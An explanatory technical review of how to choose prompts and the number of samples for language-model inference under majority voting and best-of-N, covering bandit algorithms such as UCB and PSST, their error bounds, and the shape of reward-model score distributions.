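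With unlimited votes, majority voting is right exactly when the correct answer is the most common one, whatever its probability. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) concludes from this that there is no systematic reason for more varied answers to help majority voting, and that they can hurt it if they lower the rank of the correct answer. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that even when votes are weighted by each answer's true quality, in some cases voting keeps failing however many samples it gets, because the wrong answers are too common.

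Althoubi (2026) measured how widely real wrong answers scatter in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The study sampled eight answers per problem from two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with step-by-step reasoning on or off, and estimated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. The Bernoulli model in effect assumes that this probability is 1, while six equally likely wrong answers would make it 1/6. The ranges in the table cover the two model sizes.

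| Benchmark | Type of answer | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Open-ended mathematics | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |
| AMC | Open-ended mathematics | 0.16–0.22 | 0.25–0.59 |
| MATH-500 | Open-ended mathematics | 0.30–0.38 | 0.49–0.51 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four options | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |

For three votes, the Bernoulli formula omits only this coincidence probability, c. With c included, the chance of success is 3q² − 2q³ + q(1 − q)²(1 − c). At a success rate of q = 0.4, this chance is 0.48 for the lowest value of c in the table and 0.385 for the highest, compared with 0.352 under the Bernoulli formula.

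With unlimited votes, a correct answer with probability 0.4 loses if the most common wrong answer gets more than two thirds of the wrong votes. This share lies between the coincidence probability c and the square root of c. On an AIME problem with a typical c, the share is at most about a half, so the correct answer wins, contrary to the Bernoulli model. On a multiple-choice question with c at 0.77, the share is at least 0.77, so the correct answer loses, as the Bernoulli model predicts. Individual problems vary around these averages, and Althoubi could only measure coincidence on problems with at least two wrong answers out of eight.

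So a Bernoulli environment represents multiple choice fairly well but hard open-ended mathematics poorly. Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons, which makes the Bernoulli environment a more accurate description of the language model's errors. Reasoning also made errors rarer, with the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right falling from 0.37 to 0.14 on average.

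Spreading the wrong votes evenly, however, would be too optimistic. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on wrong answers as the share of GPT-4.1's votes that a wrong answer received when it won. Simulated votes with evenly spread errors reproduced only 34–55% of that agreement. Giving each question its own preferred wrong answers, estimated from separate runs, reproduced 81–93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME.

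The same simulation with question-specific preferences reproduced nearly all of the agreement for five open-weight models, so independent draws from a table with one probability per distinct answer describe those models' votes well. The shortfall for GPT-4.1 might mean that its samples aren't fully independent. It could also come from how the votes were collected, which Zhang and colleagues didn't control because they used a public dataset. Mahmud and colleagues' MATH environment uses such a table, storing the probabilities of the four most common answers to each problem and grouping the rest as "other".

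## Categorical environments: graded scores under best-of-N

Right-or-wrong rewards give excellent and adequate answers the same score of 1. The difference in quality matters under best-of-N, where a prompt that usually produces poor answers can still do well if it sometimes produces an excellent one. Mahmud and colleagues built a second synthetic environment, Synth-Categorical, for graded scores.

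The categorical environment has 32 prompts and 512 questions. Each arm pairs a prompt with a sample count from 1 to 32, so there are again 1,024 arms. Every answer gets two whole-number scores from −4 to 4, one for each of two objectives, which in a real task might be helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair of prompt and question, the environment stores a list of possible score pairs with their probabilities, and each sample is an independent draw from that list.

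Users differ in how much they care about each objective and about cost. The weights on the two objectives, w₁ and w₂, add up to 1 and range from 0.1 to 0.9. The weight on cost is 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Nine pairs of objective weights and three cost weights make 27 kinds of user, which Mahmud and colleagues call contexts. The reward for a batch of N answers is

max(w₁ × first score + w₂ × second score) − cost weight × N × k,

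where the maximum is over the N answers and k is the prompt's cost per sample, between 0.02 and 0.1. A selection rule has to return an arm for each context, and its result is the average reward over all of them.

Half of the design resembles Synth-Bernoulli's trap. Some prompts, called steady in this section, have a high mean and low variance, and do best when the model answers once. Others, called variable, have a lower mean and high variance, and gain more from extra samples. Each type specializes in one objective. Mahmud and colleagues also add a little noise to the probabilities for each question and perturb them again between training and testing, so the best arm in training may not be quite the best in testing.

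The appendix doesn't give the means and variances, the number of possible outcomes per question, or the number of prompts of each type. Anyone who wants to rebuild the environment will need the code, which Mahmud and colleagues have made public.

### The expected best of N draws

Let F(v) be the probability that a single draw scores v or less. If the draws are independent, all N of them score v or less with probability F(v)^N. The highest score is exactly v when all N draws are at most v but not all of them are below v. Writing v⁻ for the next lower possible value, the probability of this is F(v)^N − F(v⁻)^N, where F(v⁻) is 0 for the lowest value. Multiplying by v and adding up gives

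E[best of N] = Σ v × (F(v)^N − F(v⁻)^N), summed over every possible value v.

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, derived this formula to address the practice of training a neural network several times and reporting only the best result. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use the same difference of powers to calculate the probability that best-of-N returns a particular answer from a language model. They assume that no two answers have the same score. Ties are common on a nine-point scale, but they affect only which answer is returned, not its score.

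In an invented example with one objective, a steady prompt always scores 2, while a variable prompt scores 4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. For the variable prompt, F(0) = 0.8 and F(4) = 1, so the expected best of N is 4 × (1 − 0.8^N). This is 0.8 with one sample, 1.44 with two, 1.95 with three and 2.36 with four. It first exceeds the steady prompt's 2 at four samples and approaches 4 as N grows.

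In a categorical environment, this reversal happens on a single question, so the environment doesn't need tiers of difficulty. With right-or-wrong rewards and a perfect checker, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the success rate. This probability rises with q, so the prompt with the higher rate on a question wins at every N. Two prompts can then change places only if success rates vary across questions, as with majority voting.

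Real models show reversals with right-or-wrong rewards. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics in the ordinary way, and trained another version to solve each problem at least once in 64 attempts. The second version solved fewer problems than the first with one attempt (13.5% against 15.8%) but more with 64 (67.6% against 59.8%), taking the lead somewhere between four and eight attempts. The difference at one attempt is within the margin of error, but the difference at 64 is probably real. The comparison is between two trained models rather than two prompts, but the arithmetic is the same.

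In Synth-Categorical, the noise gives each question its own probabilities, so a researcher has to apply the formula to each question and average the results. If the variable prompt scores 4 with probability 0.1 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half, its average with one sample is still 0.8, but its expected best of four falls from 2.36 to 2.21. This is because lowering the probability from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the expected best of four by more than raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increases it.

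### Estimating the best of N from a few samples

F is unknown, so a selection rule has to estimate it. Bajgar and colleagues use the obvious method, putting the observed frequencies into the formula. With few samples, this method underestimates variable prompts on average. For the variable prompt in the example, estimates of the best of three from five samples average 1.66, while the true value is 1.95. The steady prompt's estimate is always exactly 2. A rule that used this method would therefore be biased against the prompts that best-of-N favours.

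*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an estimator without this bias. The estimator averages the highest scores from every possible group of k among the n samples. If five samples score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, six of the ten possible groups of three contain the 4, so the estimate is 2.4. A single estimate can still be far off, but the errors average to zero.

Rare high scores are hard to estimate by any method. If one prompt scores 4 with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.02, and both otherwise score 0, their averages are 0.04 and 0.08, a negligible difference on this scale, but their expected best of 32 is 1.10 and 1.90. After 100 samples of each, the better prompt will have produced more 4s only about 60% of the time. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) proved a general version of this for reinforcement learning in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*. In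 the worst case, learning to maximize the best of K attempts takes about K times as many samples as learning to maximize the average, because small chances of a large payoff must be estimated much more precisely.

### How much spread makes up for a lower mean

When scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N is the mean plus the standard deviation times a constant that depends only on N. Bajgar and colleagues give the constant as 1.163 for five samples and 1.539 for ten. A variable prompt with a lower mean therefore has a higher expected best score than a steady one when the constant exceeds the gap in means divided by the gap in standard deviations. If the steady prompt has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the variable one has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, that ratio is 1. The variable prompt's expected best score is then 1.74 with five samples, compared with 1.58 for the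 steady prompt, and 2.31 with ten, compared with 1.77.

The constant grows slowly with N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that it never exceeds the square root of 2 log N, and that going from 10 samples to 100 adds only about one standard deviation. At 32 samples, the maximum in Synth-Categorical, it is about 2.07. A bell-curve prompt whose mean is 3 points lower than another's would therefore need a standard deviation about 1.45 points higher to match its expected best score at 32 samples.

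Graded scores may not follow a bell curve, in which case their mean and variance aren't enough to predict the best of N. The three invented prompts below all have scores with mean 0 and variance 4.

| Possible scores | Best of 1 | Best of 2 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.2, otherwise −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 3.46 |
| 2 or −2 with equal probability | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise −4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

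The third prompt's variance comes from occasional terrible answers, which best-of-N discards, so sampling more than a few times gains nothing. High variance alone therefore doesn't show that a prompt benefits from more sampling. The benefit depends on the upper end of the distribution, and extra samples could help much more in one environment than in another even if both fit Mahmud and colleagues' description.

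*Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026; first presented in 2014) studies the same issue in bandit theory. It considers a searcher judged by the single highest value found, such as someone looking for the compromised machine in a network. The best arm is then the one with the heaviest upper tail, meaning that its chance of producing extreme values falls off most slowly. Such an arm often has a small mean, so rules that look for the highest mean do badly. The theory assumes that scores have no upper limit, but in Synth-Categorical no score exceeds 4. With enough free samples, every prompt that has any chance of a 4 on both objectives therefore ends up equally good, and such prompts differ only in how many samples this takes.

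A small shift between training and testing also does the most damage at the upper end. If the variable prompt's chance of a 4 drops from 0.2 to 0.15, it needs five samples instead of four to overtake the steady prompt.

### What a sample costs

In the first example, the Nth sample from the variable prompt raises the expected best score by 0.8^N, so it is worth taking as long as that gain exceeds the sample's cost. One sample from the steady prompt is always enough.

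| Cost per sample | Variable prompt: best N | Variable prompt: net value | Steady prompt: net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 3.13 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.57 | 1.90 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 1.76 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.45 | 1.50 |

The variable prompt is better when the cost per sample is below about 0.19, and the steady prompt is better above that. Two users who agree on what makes a good answer should therefore use different prompts if their costs per sample fall on opposite sides of that value.

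Synth-Categorical's weighted costs are low by this standard. They range from 0.002 per sample (lowest cost times lowest weight) to 0.1 (highest cost times highest weight). The variable prompt in the example would win over that whole range, with 27 samples at a cost of 0.002 and 10 at 0.1. For prompts this different, the cost weights change the best number of samples but not the best prompt. Prompts closer in spread would switch rank at lower costs, but Mahmud and colleagues don't report how often that happens in their 200 random environments.

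Subtracting a cost from a score also assumes that the two share a unit. A researcher who invents both can give them the same unit. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, point out that many reward models learn only to rank answers to the same question, so it isn't clear what a raw score minus a cost means. They replace each score with its percentile among the answers the model would give to that question. This works for choosing N, but not for choosing a prompt if each prompt's percentiles are calculated from its own answers. The best of N continuous scores has an expected percentile of N/(N + 1) whatever the distribution, so prompts with steady scores would look identical to prompts with variable ones.

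### Plans that no arm allows

Each arm in this environment is one prompt with a fixed number of samples, but a plan that mixes prompts can do better. Poiani and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that almost always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If only the better of two attempts counts, two safe actions are worth about 0.5 and two risky ones 0.44, but one of each is worth about 0.62. In the example with a cost of 0.1, taking one sample from the steady prompt and seven from the variable one has a net value of 2.78, compared with 2.57 for the best single-prompt arm.

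Stopping early helps even more. Drawing from the variable prompt one answer at a time and stopping at the first 4 takes five draws on average, for a net value of 3.5. According to Jacobson and colleagues, stopping at a fixed threshold is optimal when the distribution is known and only the number of answers matters. In practice the user also has to wait for each answer, so Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches. Mahmud and colleagues leave such adaptive schedules to future work. The best arm in Synth-Categorical is therefore only the best fixed plan, and a rule that always finds it may still achieve much less than the same prompts would allow with early stopping.

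### The second objective

With two objectives, best-of-N picks the answer with the highest weighted sum, so the user's weights affect both which answer is picked and its score. The same prompt can produce steady scores for one user and variable scores for another.

Another invented pair consists of a balanced prompt and a lopsided one. The balanced prompt always scores 1 on both objectives. Half the time, the lopsided prompt scores 4 on the first objective and −4 on the second, and the other half, the scores are reversed. The table leaves out costs.

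| Weight on first objective | Lopsided, best of 1 | Lopsided, best of 2 | Lopsided, best of 5 | Balanced, any N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1 |

A user who weights the objectives equally gives every lopsided answer a score of 0, so drawing more samples doesn't improve the best score. A user with a weight of 0.9 sees scores of 3.2 and −3.2, and needs only two samples to prefer the lopsided prompt. In a large batch, both objectives reach 4, but never in the same answer. A researcher therefore can't work out the best of N from the two objectives separately, and the environment has to store the probabilities of pairs of scores.

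Mahmud and colleagues found that preferences also affected the best choice with a real model. They compared two prompts on requests from the Helpful-Harmless dataset, drawing up to 24 answers for each of 1,000 queries and scoring them with reward models. Both the better prompt and the best number of samples changed with the preference weights, and one prompt was always better when helpfulness had more weight. No single choice therefore suits everyone, though two prompts are too few to show how common this is.

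The synthetic version may exaggerate the effect of preferences. The appendix seems to describe a setup where all the steady prompts specialize in one objective and all the variable prompts in the other. If so, a user's weights on the objectives largely determine whether a steady or variable prompt is chosen. A design with both steady and variable specialists in each objective would separate the effect of spread from the effect of the weights.

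### Defeating a screen by construction

One shortcut is to test every prompt with single answers, then search over sample counts only for the best few. Mahmud and colleagues use a screen of this kind, and acknowledge that someone can construct a task on which it does badly unless it keeps every prompt.

Suppose 31 of the 32 prompts always score 2 and the last is the variable prompt from the first example. With single answers the variable prompt averages 0.8, so a screen that keeps 31 prompts will drop the only one worth sampling repeatedly. With 0.1 deducted per sample, the user ends up with 1.90 instead of 2.57. Screening with more samples makes this mistake more certain because it measures the single-answer averages more accurately.

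The researcher can also make the loss as large as the scale permits. Suppose the steady prompts always score −3, and the variable prompt scores 4 with probability 0.1 and −4 otherwise. The variable prompt still has the lower average, at −3.2, but with 32 free samples its expected best is 3.73, nearly 7 points higher than anything the screen would keep. This failure proves that the screen has no general guarantee, but the size of the loss depends on the invented numbers.

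Screening held back the search in Synth-Categorical. In Mahmud and colleagues' tuning runs, a version that screened prompts down to four per context improved from 2.77 with a budget of 3,000 answers to 2.88 with 40,000. UCB, which doesn't screen, improved from 2.83 to 3.00. The gap may have widened because the screen removed good prompts that later sampling couldn't bring back, although the two rules also differ in other ways. Final scores stayed between 2.87 and 2.89 as the screen's share of the budget varied from 5% to 40%.

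## The exploration rules being compared

Mahmud and colleagues ran their exploration rules at six budgets, from 3,000 to 40,000 answers. With 32 prompts and 32 sample counts, trying each of the 1,024 arms once takes 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 16,896 answers, so three of the budgets are too small to try every arm. A rule also has to return an arm for each of the three cost weights in Synth-Bernoulli, or for each of the 27 contexts in Synth-Categorical. The search is feasible only because answers collected for one arm also provide evidence about others.

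### Using the same answers more than once

Once a rule has 32 answers to one question from a prompt, it can split them into smaller batches, such as two batches of 16, six batches of five with two answers left over, or 32 single answers. Trying a prompt's largest arm therefore also tries each of its other 31 arms at least once, so trying every arm of all 32 prompts takes 1,024 answers instead of 16,896.

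Cutting a batch of 32 answers into groups of 17 gives only one try of the 17-sample arm and leaves 15 answers unused. Averaging over every possible group of 17, as the unbiased best-of-N estimator in the previous section does, would use all 32.

The same answers can also be reused in every context, because a context only changes the weights on the objectives. Suppose three answers score 4 and −2, 1 and 1, and −1 and 3 on the two objectives. Before costs, the first answer is best for a user who puts a weight of 0.9 on the first objective, with a weighted score of 3.4. The third is best for a user who puts a weight of 0.1 on it, with a score of 2.6.

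Splitting a batch into separate tries doesn't give independent evidence about a prompt, because every sample in the batch answers the same question. Three batches of 32 give 96 tries of the one-sample arm, but they cover at most three questions. In Synth-Bernoulli, three random questions include no hard one about 46% of the time. When that happens, a deceiving prompt will look at least as good as an all-rounder.

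### Uniform sampling, epsilon-greedy, softmax and UCB

The four standard rules share answers across contexts and sample counts, but when choosing what to sample next, they ignore both this sharing and the number of answers each arm uses.

Uniform sampling tries every arm equally often, in one large batch, and then picks the arm with the highest average reward in each context. A budget of 40,000 allows two tries of each arm. After reuse, each one-sample arm has 1,056 tries, but each 32-sample arm still has only two. If the same number of answers were all drawn in batches of 32, each 32-sample arm would have 33 tries, and every smaller arm would have at least as many.

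Epsilon-greedy draws a context at random at each step. With probability 1 − ε it tries the arm with the highest average reward so far in that context, and with probability ε it tries a random arm. Mahmud and colleagues set ε to 0.15. If each try takes 16.5 samples on average, a budget of 40,000 samples allows about 2,400 tries, about 360 of them random. That is few for 1,024 arms, so the rule depends heavily on reused answers to correct an early mistake about which arm is best.

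Softmax picks each arm with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the arm's average reward so far and τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the rule favours arms with high averages. If one arm averages 0.9 and the other 1,023 average 0.5, softmax with τ = 1 picks the best arm 0.15% of the time, hardly more often than a random choice would. With τ = 0.05, it picks that arm 74% of the time. Softmax can therefore behave like uniform sampling or like a greedy rule depending on τ, but Mahmud and colleagues don't state their temperature.

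UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and tries the arm with the highest total. The index of arm i after t tries in all is

UCBᵢ(t) = μ̂ᵢ(t) + c √(ln t / nᵢ(t)),

where μ̂ᵢ(t) is the arm's average reward so far, nᵢ(t) is the number of times the rule has tried it, and c sets the size of the bonus. Take t = 1,000 and c = 0.1. An arm that has averaged 0.80 over 100 tries has an index of 0.826, while an arm that has averaged 0.70 over four tries has an index of 0.831, so UCB tries the second arm next. If that arm keeps averaging 0.70, its bonus soon shrinks and the first arm regains the lead.

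The UCB index doesn't account for how many answers a try uses. If a one-sample arm and a 32-sample arm have almost the same index, UCB picks the one with the higher index, even when it uses 32 times as many answers. But the larger batch also yields more reusable evidence, so a rule that simply preferred smaller batches wouldn't necessarily do better.

Epsilon-greedy, softmax and UCB use the previous result to choose each try, so they have to send their requests to the model one at a time. Many language model providers charge less for requests sent in bulk, and Mahmud and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer a rule that works in a few large rounds.

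### Sequential halving and TRIPLE

Sequential halving drops the worse half of the arms after each round until one remains. It splits the budget equally among the rounds, and within a round it tries every remaining arm equally often. With 32 one-sample arms and a budget of 3,000 answers, there are five rounds of 600. Each remaining arm gets 18 tries in the first round, then 37, 75, 150 and finally 300. Poor arms are therefore dropped after few tries, which leaves more for the close comparisons at the end.

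TRIPLE, the prompt-selection method of Shi and colleagues, includes a version of sequential halving that samples one answer per try. In one of their main experiments, it had 30 prompts and a budget of 150 answers, so it dropped half of the prompts after seeing a single answer from each. Even so, on 12 tasks that Shi and colleagues had selected to be neither too easy nor too hard for GPT-3.5, it chose prompts that scored on average 15% higher than those chosen by equal sampling and 5% higher than those chosen by UCB. With 900 answers, all the methods did about equally well.

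The evidence for halving over UCB is mixed. Shi and colleagues note that a 2023 study of prompt optimization by Pryzant and colleagues compared UCB with sequential halving and successive rejects, and found UCB better.

Other versions of TRIPLE share evidence between prompts. One groups prompts with similar wording and first looks for the best group, and another trains a function to predict a prompt's score from a numerical representation of its text. These can work with 150 prompts and only 100 answers, which are too few for plain sequential halving to try every prompt once. The rules that Mahmud and colleagues compare share evidence between contexts and sample counts, but treat prompts as unrelated.

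TRIPLE doesn't search over sample counts, so Mahmud and colleagues use it to measure what a user loses by optimizing the prompt alone. They include two versions, both adapted to choose a prompt for each context. One always uses a single sample, and the other assigns each question a random number of samples.

Elimination can also remove arms because they have succeeded. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, treat each question as an arm, drop it once one of its answers scores above a threshold, and use the remaining budget on the unsolved questions. On a set of 500 competition problems, this raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points over giving every question the same number of answers. The method requires a scorer that can recognize a right answer while the system is in use. The rules compared here instead fix one sample count per context beforehand and apply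 it to every question.

### Prompt Scaling via Sequential Trimming

PSST, the rule that Mahmud and colleagues propose, adapts sequential halving to arms that overlap and differ in price. It works as follows:

1. Mark every arm as active in every context.
2. Divide the budget equally among R rounds, where R is the base-2 logarithm of the number of arms, rounded up.
3. At the start of a round, list the arms that are still active in at least one context. Find each prompt's largest sample count on that list, and add these counts up to get M, the cost of trying every listed prompt once at its largest count.
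4. Divide the round's budget by M and round down. Try each listed prompt that many times at its largest count, drawing a random question for each try, and send all the requests together.
5. Score the answers, cut the batches up, and estimate the reward of every active arm in every context.
6. In each context separately, drop the worse half of the active arms.

After the last round, each context has one arm left. The only choice PSST leaves to the user is the budget.

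With 1,024 arms there are ten rounds, so a budget of 40,000 answers allows 4,000 per round. In the first round, all 32 prompts still have their 32-sample arm, so one pass over the prompts takes M = 32 × 32 = 1,024 answers. The round's budget covers 3.9 passes, which rounds down to three tries per prompt and uses 3,072 answers. The remaining 928 are too few for another pass, and the published algorithm does not carry them over.

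Three tries are very few for comparing 32-sample arms. With right-or-wrong rewards and no cost, an arm's average after three votes can take only four values, so many arms will tie. PSST tolerates this better than a rule that picks a winner immediately, because the best arm only has to finish in the upper half. The published algorithm draws questions separately for each try, so a prompt can gain from drawing easier questions than the others. Using the same three questions for every prompt would be fairer.

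How quickly the measurements improve depends on which arms PSST drops. If every context keeps the same 16 prompts after the first round, M falls to 512 and each prompt gets seven tries in the second round. If a context with free samples keeps all 32 prompts at sample counts 17 to 32, M stays at 1,024 and the second round is no more precise than the first. A prompt stays on the list if even one context keeps it, so 27 kinds of user with different preferences can keep M high for many rounds.

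As written, PSST also estimates rewards in each round from that round's answers alone. Mahmud and colleagues recommend pooling the answers from all rounds, which previous work on halving rules had found helpful. At a budget of 40,000, pooling would increase the number of tries used to estimate a 32-sample arm's reward in the second round from three to six, even if M hadn't fallen.

When the budget is below 10,240 answers, a round's share is less than 1,024, and the rounding in step 4 gives every prompt zero tries in the first round. If the formula is followed literally, PSST would then drop half of its arms with no evidence. Three of the six tested budgets (3,000, 5,000 and 10,000) are below that limit. The limit varies with the number of prompts, from 6,400 answers in the environments with 20 prompts to 16,896 in the one with 48.

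Mahmud and colleagues report results for PSST at a budget of 3,000, so their program must do something else, but neither the paper nor its appendix explains what. Rounding up, as TRIPLE does, would guarantee at least one try per prompt but exceed the budget. If M halved every round, a nominal budget of 3,000 would produce about 4,300 answers. Using smaller batches in the early rounds would keep to the budget but leave the largest arms untested. The choice could change how the rules rank at small budgets, so anyone rebuilding PSST should take this step from the project's public code instead of the formula.

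The published step 6 has a similar slip. It removes half of the arms, rounded up. This works for 1,024 arms, but with 25 prompts the search starts with 800, and the rule would leave none after ten rounds. Standard sequential halving keeps the larger half when the number of arms is odd.

### Top-K screening

Top-K screening, the shortcut from the previous section, divides a fifth of the budget equally among the prompts and uses it to sample single answers (N = 1). In each context, it keeps the K prompts with the highest average reward, cost included, and runs PSST on them with the rest of the budget. Mahmud and colleagues test K = 1, 4 and 8. With K = 1, the method chooses the best single-answer prompt first and then the number of samples, which is the two-stage procedure they argue against.

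The table shows how screening changes the calculations with 32 prompts and K = 4. It uses the published formulas and assumes that every context keeps the same four prompts, which leaves 128 arms and seven rounds.

| Budget | Full PSST: first-round tries per prompt | Screening: single answers per prompt | PSST after screening: first-round tries per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
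| 5,000 | 0 | 31 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 62 | 8 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 125 | 17 |
| 30,000 | 2 | 187 | 26 |
| 40,000 | 3 | 250 | 35 |

Screening therefore gives the surviving prompts about 12 times as many initial measurements at the largest budget, and it largely avoids the rounding problem at the smallest. The gain is smaller if the contexts disagree about which prompts to keep. At a budget of 3,000, the formula falls to zero again once the contexts together keep more than ten prompts.

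The screen measures accuracy imprecisely at small budgets. For a prompt that is right 70% of the time, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 11 percentage points with 18 answers and 3 points with 250. More data reduces this error, but it doesn't stop the screen from dropping prompts that do well only with many samples.

### What the error bound guarantees

Mahmud and colleagues prove that full PSST returns the best arm in every context with probability at least

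1 − 3CR × exp(−T / (R × min(2P·H₁, 8C·H₂))),

where C is the number of contexts, R the number of rounds, T the budget and P the number of prompts. H₁ measures difficulty. It is the largest value of N̄/Δ² over all contexts and all arms except the best, where Δ is the gap in expected reward between that arm and the best one, and N̄ is the average of 32 and the best arm's own sample count. H₂ is the same except that each arm's term is multiplied by its rank, so it is much larger than H₁ when many arms are close to the best.

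Suppose that in all three contexts of Synth-Bernoulli the best arm uses one sample and every other arm is worse by 0.1. Then N̄ is 16.5 and H₁ is 1,650, so 2P·H₁ is 105,600, which is far below the term with H₂. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of success takes a budget of about 7.9 million answers, or 15.4 million if the best arm uses 32 samples instead of one.

At a budget of 40,000, the formula's lower bound on the probability of success is −86, so it guarantees nothing. The bound becomes positive only at about 4.8 million answers. At 40,000, it would be positive only if the best arm led every other arm by about 1.1, which is more than the difference between always right and always wrong. Pooling answers across rounds can remove at most one factor of R, which is ten here, and even then the 95% guarantee would need about 20 times the largest budget tested.

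Gaps in these environments can also be much smaller than 0.1. When samples carry no penalty in Synth-Bernoulli, at least two arms always tie for best, so Δ is zero and H₁ is infinite. Because the theorem covers all contexts jointly, it guarantees nothing for this environment at any budget. Penalizing samples breaks the tie but can leave tiny gaps. For the all-rounder prompt in the earlier example, which succeeds at a rate of 0.7 on every question, 17 samples beat 19 by about 0.0003 at the middle cost weight. If that prompt were the best, guaranteeing the right choice in that context would take more than a trillion answers.

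No user would notice the difference between those two arms, so a bound on simple regret would suit the problem better.

The theorem is more useful for showing how the required budget scales. According to Mahmud and colleagues, sequential halving without any sharing of answers would need a budget larger by a factor on the order of C × 32, which is 96 for Synth-Bernoulli and 864 for Synth-Categorical. A direct count also shows a large difference, since trying every arm once for each of three contexts separately takes 50,688 answers, about 50 times as many as one shared pass. This supports reusing answers, but UCB and the other standard rules in the comparison reuse them too, so the simulations are needed to test whether PSST beats those rules at realistic budgets.

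### How the comparison scores a rule

A rule's score is its average contextual return, which is the expected reward of the arm it returns for each context, averaged over the contexts. In the earlier Synth-Bernoulli example, the all-rounder's best arms had expected rewards of 0.99, 0.89 and 0.74 at the three cost weights, for an average of 0.873. A rule that wrongly chose the deceiving prompt at the highest cost weight would get 0.71 instead of 0.74, lowering its average by 0.01. The same mistake when samples are free would lower the average by 0.07. Unlike the error bound, this measure penalizes errors in proportion to the reward they lose.

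Mahmud and colleagues average each score over 200 runs, with one run per generated environment in the synthetic case. For the recorded environments, they reshuffle the same questions for each run, search on 80% of them and test on the other 20%. They estimate the returned arms' rewards from 10,000 test samples.

Each comparison of two rules uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on paired runs. The test takes the difference between the two rules' scores in each run and ranks these differences by absolute size. It then checks whether the ranks of the positive differences add up to much more or much less than the ranks of the negative ones. Pairing matters because some random environments offer higher rewards than others, and subtracting one score from the other removes that variation.

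With many pairs of rules, some are likely to differ by luck, so Holm's correction is applied within each combination of environment and budget. Eight rules, for example, form 28 pairs, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, the next below 0.05/27, and so on until one fails. The correction doesn't extend across the 36 combinations.

With 200 paired runs, the test can also detect differences too small to matter, so a significant win should be read together with its size. Runs in the recorded environments overlap heavily because they reuse the same questions. A significant result there means a rule wins reliably across reshuffles of that dataset, which is a weaker result than winning on new questions.

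Mahmud and colleagues tuned UCB, epsilon-greedy and the screen's share of the budget on the same six environments in which they compare the rules, using 20% of the data, and chose one setting of each for all six. Tuning on the test environments should favour the tuned rules over full PSST, which has nothing to tune. But the tuning wasn't thorough enough to rule out a better setting for the baselines:

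- For UCB they tried values of c from 0.1 to 8 and chose 0.1, the lowest on the list. A still lower value might have done better. A single value also has to serve rewards on very different scales. In Synth-Categorical with 5,000 answers, c = 2 scored 2.93, compared with 2.88 for the chosen value.
- For epsilon-greedy the appendix lists settings from 0.50 to 0.95, although the chosen ε is 0.15. The listed numbers are presumably the chance of picking the leader, which would make the chosen setting 0.85. At a budget of 40,000, a setting of 0.50 did at least as well in all six environments, though never by more than 0.01.
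- For softmax the appendix reports no tuning at all.

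## What real reward-model scores look like and what a probability table keeps

The invented prompts in the section on graded scores had only two or three possible scores each. A real reward model returns a decimal number, so the scores of many answers to one question form a histogram, and its upper end determines how much best-of-N can gain. Several papers since 2025 have plotted such histograms. Each histogram covers repeated answers to one question under fixed instructions, so the plots show which shapes occur, but not whether real prompts divide into steady and variable ones as Synth-Categorical assumes.

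### Humps, skew and upper tails

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, sampled 1,024 answers to each of nine grade-school arithmetic questions from Tülu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The reward-model scores formed two humps, which they fitted with a mixture of two bell curves with different centres and widths. They saw the same pattern with all three reward models they used. They suspect it arises because reward models are trained on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to push the scores of the two kinds apart.

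But arithmetic answers are also either right or wrong, and that alone would produce two groups of scores if the reward model can tell them apart. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In its plot of scores from Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, right and wrong answers each form roughly a bell curve, with a higher mean for the right ones. The plot pools answers to many questions, so it doesn't show that the same holds within each one. For single questions, Wan and colleagues usually found one bell curve, and occasionally a cluster of high scores with a few very low ones.

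Score distributions with one peak and with two do not necessarily conflict. An equal mixture of two equally wide bell curves has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Scores will therefore form a single broad peak if the reward model separates right from wrong answers less sharply, or if the language model always answers the question correctly.

Both papers use the central limit theorem to explain the bell curves. That theorem concerns sums of many small, independent contributions, and nobody has shown that a reward model's score is such a sum, so the histograms are better evidence than the theorem that the scores follow a bell curve.

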